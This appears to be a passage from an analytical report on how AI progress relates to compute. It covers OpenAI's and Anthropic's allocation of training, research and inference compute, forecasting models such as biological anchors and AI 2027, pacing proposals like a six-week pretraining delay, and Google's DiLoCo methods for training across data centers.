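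OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, each trial costs more on a larger model, and OpenAI needed suitable problems for the model to practice on. It also faced competitive pressure not to wait. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

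A full count of a run's FLOP includes reinforcement learning, but at first the amount was too small to notice. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 100 units of pretraining and one of post-training, the total would change as follows:

| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
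| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase barely enlarges the run, but the third requires a run more than five times as large. Epoch AI had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis of the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's first two major reasoning models. It expected reinforcement learning to catch up with the largest training budgets within perhaps a year and then to grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. The savings that made GPT-5 possible were therefore temporary, because once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, a developer that wants much more of it needs a larger run.

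FLOP counts also understate how much hardware reinforcement learning occupies. During this training, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Counting chip-hours would give reinforcement learning more weight than counting FLOP does.

### Longer reasoning when the model is used

A reasoning model can improve its answer by working for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches, and each additional word takes more computation. Developers call this inference scaling. It requires no further training, so two users can get quite different performance from the same model depending on how much computing time they pay for.

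Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares inference scaling with further reinforcement learning, using published scores of OpenAI's reasoning models. Ord found that increasing inference compute 100-fold improved scores as much as increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold. If this relationship is steady, a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use of the model.

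Ord's result is compatible with Epoch AI's more favorable view of reinforcement learning in 2025, because it was feasible then for developers to multiply a tiny compute budget by 100, but it would not be feasible to do so again. The two analyses point to different measures for the future. If Epoch AI is right that developers will return to larger runs, the size of the largest run should become informative again. If Ord is right, a growing part of what the best models can do will depend on the compute available for inference, which is counted in a developer's total compute and in the world's stock of chips.

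### More efficient methods

Developers also learn to get more from each operation, for example with better model designs and cleaner training data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements in methods shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between 2023 and early 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, found efficiency gains somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

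Analysts can't measure such gains directly by counting chips or FLOP, and can only infer them when a model scores higher than expected for its compute. However, the experiments that lead to better methods do count toward a developer's R&D compute.

Developers can improve a small model by training it on a larger model's output. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. The two models can come from different companies. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A FLOP count for MiniMax's runs would leave out the compute Anthropic had used for Claude.

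### Where OpenAI's compute went

The final runs' small share of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 shrinks further once inference is counted, as Epoch AI's breakdown shows:

| Use in 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last three months of that year. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training. It also reported $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread it over four years, R&D spending was $7 billion and the final runs were an even smaller share of it.

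Epoch AI priced the GPT-4.5 run at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the highest values for the number of chips, the duration and the price, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of R&D spending. The conclusion that most R&D compute went elsewhere therefore holds without a precise figure for the size of GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, or 55 percent of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on compute. That share is consistent with Epoch AI's later estimate of a roughly even split between R&D and inference. R&D compute spending grew by about 80 percent in the year when OpenAI's main new model came from a smaller training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Of the available measures, R&D compute would have given the least misleading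 picture of OpenAI's progress that year.

The amount of compute needed for exploration also affects how quickly others can catch up. Denain and Wu reason that a trailing company can copy what already works, skip many experiments and put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, with a share of 23 percent compared with OpenAI's 10 percent. Z.ai, at 12 percent, doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. Three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

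The line between R&D and inference is becoming less clear as researchers hand more work to AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Running those agents counts as inference, but their work contributes to the next model.

### What holds across many models

GPT-5 is one case, and training compute is still a good predictor across many models. In a regression by Mertens and colleagues covering 809 models, compute, release period and developer together explain 53 percent of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores. For 122 models from major developers, they explain 64 percent, with compute alone contributing 45 percentage points.

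The regression relates compute to the odds of a correct answer:

log-odds of a correct answer = 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute would thus raise a model's score from 50 to about 69 percent, after correcting for guessing. Given the uncertainty in the coefficient, the new score could be anywhere from roughly 60 to 76 percent. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, the same increase would raise the score only to about 61 percent.

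After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as models at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute. On a mathematics test, the gap was 186-fold. GPT-5 probably used several times less compute than GPT-4.5, a difference well within this variation. Compute is a reliable guide to which of two models is more capable when they differ by a factor of a thousand, but a poor one when the factor is three.

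Mertens and colleagues probably overstate the role of compute for the top models, because their estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is so high. They found that performance improved by 2.5 in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and that the added compute alone would have produced an improvement of 2.9. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same coefficient gives 1.9, or about three-quarters of the actual improvement. Compute is still by far the largest factor, and it remained the largest when the researchers removed the website's estimates and reran the regression.

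With the lower figure, most of GPT-4.5's unusual inefficiency in their results also disappears. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, found no such weakness. He fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Larger-scale pretraining had worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

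Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score the best models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether that score changes over time. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, fitting curves to the earlier models and testing those curves on the later ones. The curves still described the newer models well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so a forecaster relying on pretraining compute would have underestimated newer models' mathematical ability.

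The main weakness in this evidence is its limited coverage of reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them for lack of data on inference compute, and when these were added back, progress at the top appeared to depend less on scale. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also omits top performers such as o1 because compute estimates were unavailable.

Progress sped up while the best models' training runs were growing slowly. Their training compute increased less than threefold from GPT-4 in two and a half years, or at most about 1.6-fold a year, while the most compute-intensive runs were growing 5-fold a year. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into an index of capability, and found that the best score on it began rising 90 percent faster around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the pace since the first reasoning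 models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

### Larger runs in 2026 and fewer published figures

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon be too large to expand cheaply and OpenAI was adding many more chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. It was the company's largest training project so far, according to the Yicai news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

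OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the model's performance, and reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's largest training run had again produced its best model.

The size of the run can't be calculated from the number of GPUs alone. Suppose that pretraining used exactly 100,000 chips for 100 days at 30 percent of peak. The total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s using 16-bit numbers, but five times as much, 1.3 × 10²⁷, on GB200s using 8-bit numbers. The largest run of known size in a summary by Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is between the two totals, so an outsider who knew only the GPU count couldn't tell whether Astra's run was larger or smaller.

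A model's price is not a reliable guide to the size of its training run. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process), 15 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Lockwood took the high price as a sign that the model was large. Astra costs $10, according to 李 in *欢迎进入AGI时代”！OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，10万GPU训练，网安能力首达“关键”级*, even though it came from a larger training project.

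The lack of training compute figures is a general problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. Its list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP already lacked numbers for eight, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch inferred belonged there from their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, which matters wherever a law depends on training compute. Benchmark scores can't fill these gaps for reasoning models, because a high score may reflect long inference instead of a large training run.

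*Trends in AI* still puts the growth of frontier training runs since 2020 at fivefold a year, but recent figures for closed models are so few that this average is weak evidence of how fast the largest runs grew in 2026. Outsiders now know more about developers' total compute than about their largest runs. The 90 percent range for OpenAI's total compute use in December 2025 spans less than a factor of two, while Astra's pretraining compute is uncertain by a factor of five even if its duration is assumed.

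## Which compute figure the forecasts of AI progress use

Since 2020, forecasters have shifted their focus from the compute used in the largest training run to a company's total compute and how the company divides it. The earliest models estimated the compute needed to build one powerful AI system. Later models also include the compute for running many copies of that system and for the experiments that lead to the next one. Forecasters have predicted the hardware fairly well but have made larger errors about how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

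### The largest run someone would pay for

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known early forecast in 2020. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call her report "biological anchors" because she used comparisons with biology to estimate the training compute required. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs in its first 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation animal brains did over the course of evolution. She put most weight on anchors in between, which were estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network that does roughly as much computing per second as a brain.

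The other half of the forecast was the largest run that someone would pay for:

affordable FLOP = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the largest training run someone can afford matches the size of the run required. The required size shrinks over time as methods improve. Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, and that the budget would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Her median date was around 2050, which she revised two years later to about 2040.

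Her compute figure was close. At the chip prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5 and 30 percent of 16-bit peak speed, $1 billion buys 4 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the Grok 4 run used in 2025. Her forecast of progress in methods was much further off. She expected the compute needed for a given ability to halve every two or three years, which is a 1.6- to 2-fold fall over two years. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold fall from shared methods alone between 2023 and early 2025.

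Cotra's forecast also did not model what happens after training. It would predict that a developer with ten thousand chips and one with ten million would reach transformative AI on the same date if both could afford the same training run.

### Compute for running many copies

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that term in a 2023 model of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once someone has trained a system with enough effective compute and there is enough compute to run as many copies as the task needs. Effective compute is the FLOP in the training run multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to those of 2020. As AI takes over parts of research, chips and methods improve faster, which allows AI to take over further tasks.

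Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and that AI able to do a fifth of it would need 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. In his median result, AI took about three years to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it.

The largest runs of 2026 are probably around 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods had improved 7.5-fold every two years since 2020, they would now be about 420 times as efficient, and effective compute would be about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about 1/240 of what Davidson estimated would be needed to automate even the first fifth of cognitive work. AI's growing role in AI research suggests that Davidson set the requirement too high, or that research at AI companies is easier to automate than most work.

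A simple calculation shows why he needed the second condition. Suppose a company runs inference on 1 million H100e at a tenth of their 16-bit peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. Suppose its model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and each copy produces 50 tokens a second. These numbers are illustrative.

copies = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)

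copies = 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 50) = 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 million

The answer depends heavily on the size of the model, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token:

| FLOP per token | Copies on 1 million H100e |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 100 million |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 10 million |
| 2 × 10¹² | 1 million |

Using 8-bit numbers would double every figure in the right-hand column. The share of peak performance that chips achieve is also uncertain, because chips that generate text are often idle while data loads from memory.

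Chip location barely matters for running copies of an AI model, because the copies don't need a fast link to one another. A million H100-equivalents spread across twenty buildings can run as many copies as a million in one building.

### World stock, company share and division among uses

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The accompanying compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, starts with the world's total AI compute. Dean estimated this at 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 and projected that it would grow 2.25-fold a year, to about 100 million by December 2027. He projected that the leading company's share would rise from 5–10 percent in 2025 to 15–20 percent at the end of 2027, with its compute growing 3.4-fold a year to reach 20 million H100e.

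In the last step, Dean divided the company's compute among training, experiments, generating training data, serving customers and running AI researchers. He expected the shares for experiments and generated data to grow. He projected that by the end of 2027 the leader could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on only 6 percent of its compute, or 1.2 million H100e. The formula above gives a similar number, roughly 900,000 copies of the illustrative model on the same compute, using Dean's figure of 500 words a second for that speed and about four tokens for every three words.

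Hardware has so far followed the forecast closely:

| | Dean's growth rates | Epoch AI's estimates and trends |
|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million working |
| Leading developer, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| World, end of 2026 | 41 million | 53 million sold, 33 to 42 million working |
| Leading developer, end of 2026 | 5.9 million | about 7 million |

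The last two rows of the right-hand column are projections. The world figure extends the sales trend since 2024, and the other assumes that OpenAI's compute will quadruple again in 2026, which Epoch AI considers likely. The power forecasts for 2027 also agree. Dean expected the leader to need about 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for that year.

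None of this tests how *AI 2027* gets from compute to capability. *AI 2027* separately estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, which it put in early 2027, and how much such AI would then speed up research. In the scenario, superintelligence follows within the year. A forecaster could accept every number in the table and still expect superintelligence decades later.

### Research as a product of labor and compute

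In the AI Futures Project's current model, human researchers, AI systems that help them, and compute for experiments together produce better methods. These methods multiply the value of training compute, and the product, called effective compute, determines how capable the next AI is. More capable AI then adds to the research labor. To convert effective compute to capability, the version released in December 2025 relied on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on how long a software task AI can complete.

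This model has separate inputs for training compute and experiment compute, so its results differ between a company that builds a larger cluster for one run and a company that uses the same chips for experiments. The 2025 version put full automation of coding a few years later than the *AI 2027* scenario did. The group has since revised the model, so 2026 hardware is a weaker test of it than of Dean's forecast.

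Two findings from late 2026 are directly relevant to which compute figure to use as an input. One is about how much of recent progress came from training compute, and the other is about what happens when a company holds back a single run.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, where they examined internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

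Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. An analyst who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed most of the acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't check the case for the 80 percent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

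If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress and training compute is the other. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to make up the whole difference:

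required speedup in methods = 1 + 1 ÷ (share of earlier progress that came from methods)

*My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60 to 80 percent, which gives a speedup of 2.7 to 2.25. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3.

Labor is also only one input to research. Cotra assumes that experiment compute matters equally, so the pace of research is proportional to the square root of each. A company that adds only labor needs four times as much to double the pace and nine times as much to triple it. Later ideas are also harder to find, so she settles on a labor speedup of about 10-fold today. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

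Her calculation holds experiment compute to its old path, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is where it goes wrong. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

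Suppose AI multiplies labor by *K* and the company also multiplies its R&D compute by *K*. The pace is then multiplied by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*, with labor accounting for 55 percent of the acceleration and compute for 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to R&D compute. Equal growth in labor and compute also lowers Cotra's numbers, because a two- or threefold faster pace would take only two or three times the labor, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

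METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not R&D compute. However, Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic about as much as the last, which he concedes is probably false. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. The more steeply the cost of an extra chip rises, the less compute Anthropic will add and the larger AI's share of the credit will be. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share returns to 80 percent only if that cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

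Anthropic's spending is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had estimated around $3 billion for the first quarter. This roughly threefold rise came during the period of faster progress, but Anthropic's revenue was also rising fast, and much of the new compute may have gone to customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers its compute allocation as one of three measures the public could track. A record of that allocation going back to 2024 would show whether R&D compute grew faster when progress sped up.

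The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice its earlier rate and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. On Tadepalli's figures, AI still contributes the largest single share of the speedup, but the attribution to AI is much less clear.

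### A six-week delay to one training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The company's other research continued. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

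In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to the largest training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. A forecaster who looks only at the largest run might expect those capabilities to arrive six weeks later too.

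Most of the difference comes from the structure of the forecasting model. During the six weeks, researchers keep testing ideas with their existing AI systems and experiment compute, so methods keep improving. The run that starts in January can use those methods and should produce a better model than a November run would have. The company permanently loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. A loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 is what one would expect if working with the older model slowed research by 5 to 7 percent.

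Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model because they repeatedly delay AI's help with research. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to study when superintelligence would arrive.

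| Wait before each new model assists research | AI that matches top human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians. He gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, which the table splits between its last two rows. Gould and Bostock explain that even these waits cause little delay because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Their agreement with Lifland does not independently confirm his estimates, since both analyses use the same forecasting model.

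Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, whereas Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. A company can lose six weeks of sales of its next model while its research falls only a few days behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that the delay was one of several sacrifices, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the pretraining delay. Moving researchers would also reduce the labor that his model depends on, so the combined effect should be larger.

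A more basic doubt is whether better methods can replace a new pretraining run. If some abilities appear only in a larger pretrained model, six weeks of experiments on older models won't produce them, and the true delay could be close to the full 42 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit this account, with one jump at Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise steady progress. But he argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out, because progress continued at the faster pace in those models.

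Pretraining has also been improving quickly. OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration of progress in the chart over the past year or so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that a developer could stay within such a limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect pretraining loss.

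Larsen and colleagues would accept a limit on pretraining as one part of a slowdown but consider other measures more effective. The AI Futures Project favors caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, and its estimate of 2 to 3 days supports that preference. The estimate would be more persuasive if a group with a different model and no stake in the policy choice had reached a similar number.

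## Google's Decoupled DiLoCo and training across several data centers

Since 2023, Google researchers have developed low-communication methods that let distant groups of chips train one model over ordinary network links. These methods waste more compute as the number of groups grows, but with only a handful of sites the loss is much smaller than the gain from combining them. The public tests used small models, so the case for doing this at the largest scale still rests partly on simulations and on what a few companies have said about their own runs.

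### Why training favored one cluster

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To divide the work of training, developers use data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the same batch of text. At every step, each group calculates how the parameters should change, then waits until the groups have averaged their changes and updated every copy.

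The amount of data in each exchange is enormous. Epoch AI works it out for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million:

steps = 14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000

data per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

The factor of two covers sending the changes and receiving the average. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about 8 days and the whole run about 5,000 years. A link of 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) would cut the exchange to about 7 minutes. But *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing in each step takes about 20 seconds, so the chips would still be idle most of the time.

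Developers also have to split each copy of a large model among many chips, and those chips exchange data far more often. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 chips, with 64 copies of the model on 64 chips each. Within each copy, the layers were divided into eight consecutive blocks, and eight chips shared the calculations in each block.

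Chips that share a layer have to combine their results after every one or two matrix multiplications, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of about 9 microseconds each time. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels less than 2 kilometers in that time. These chips therefore have to be close together, but whole copies of the model can be much farther apart if they don't exchange updates too often.

### DiLoCo's local steps and shared updates

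Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each copy train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round works as follows:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones to get the change that has accumulated over the 500 steps.
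4. The groups send each other these accumulated changes and average them.
5. A second update rule, called the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters. Every group receives the result and begins the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction moves further each time. This carry-over gave better results than simple averaging.

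In the main experiment, eight groups took a model with 150 million parameters that had already had some ordinary training and trained it for 128 rounds. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same compute and data, while its groups communicated 500 times less. Increasing the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

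The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. For models of that size, Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be. Their figures for DeepSeek-V3 are:

| Steps between exchanges | Gbit/s to keep chips computing half the time | Gbit/s to keep them computing 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (data parallelism) | 324 | 687 |
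| 10 | 49 | 391 |
| 100 | 4 | 72 |
| 300 | 2 | 28 |

### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo reduced total traffic but not peak traffic. At each exchange, every group sent its whole model at once and waited for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes to avoid this.

First, the groups exchange the model one fragment at a time. With two fragments and 100 steps between exchanges, they might share the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. If a model has 108 layers and each fragment has three, peak traffic falls by a factor of 36. Second, the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend in the shared version a few steps later. Third, the groups send each number with 4 bits instead of 32, which reduces traffic by another factor of eight. The researchers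 found no loss of quality from the lower precision.

In Google's simulation of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo kept the chips computing 95 percent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The requirement hardly rises with the size of the model because computing time grows faster than traffic. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes on the order of *n*³ operations, but each matrix contains *n*² numbers. Doubling *n* therefore requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much data, which leaves more time to send each number.

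The simulation covered only the links between data centers, not the networks inside them. Even so, its results suggest that bandwidth is a weaker reason to build one giant cluster than it was when data centers had to exchange data at every training step.

### The cost of more copies

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Charles and colleagues measured this loss by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with one, two, four or eight DiLoCo copies. The copies exchanged updates every 30 steps. Models of the same size received the same amount of data, and the researchers searched for the best settings for each combination of size and training method. They then used the resulting trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

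The table shows how much higher or lower the loss (the error in predicting text) was than with data parallelism:

| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with compute that even 1 percent is expensive to recover. In the researchers' fit for data parallelism, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. Compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model also gets more data. The extra compute needed to make up for a higher loss is therefore:

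extra compute = (loss with DiLoCo ÷ loss with data parallelism)^(2 ÷ 0.0953)

The exponent is about 21. For eight copies, the formula gives a factor of 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.4 at 550 million and 1.25 at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI interprets the same study as showing that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. This figure is higher than 1.25 partly because Epoch AI compares against single-copy DiLoCo, which did slightly better than data parallelism.

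The penalty may be even smaller for the largest models, but the evidence is mixed. With four copies, it fell steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, where it was 0.26 percent. At 10 billion it was 0.29 percent, although the researchers had not searched for the best settings at that size.

Assuming that every eightfold increase in the number of copies costs a factor of 1.5, it is possible to estimate what a company gains by linking equal sites, each with one copy:

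| Sites | Extra compute needed | Equivalent number of sites without the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14-fold | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.31-fold | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.5-fold | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.72-fold | 9.3 |

A company with eight equal sites would waste a third of its compute but could still do a training run more than five times as large as a single site could. The last row is beyond the range Charles and colleagues tested.

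### Decoupled DiLoCo and hardware failures

Besides limited bandwidth, very large runs have to deal with frequent chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary data parallelism, each failure stops all the chips. Streaming DiLoCo has a similar weakness, because its copies still have to wait for one another.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The program needs a fragment from only one group to proceed, though it allows a short grace period for others to arrive. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data since the last exchange. A group that fails misses some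 updates, and if it returns after a long absence, it copies the current model from a healthy group.

The researchers simulated failures in systems far larger than the roughly thousand chips they physically used. They calculated what share of the chips' time would go to useful training:

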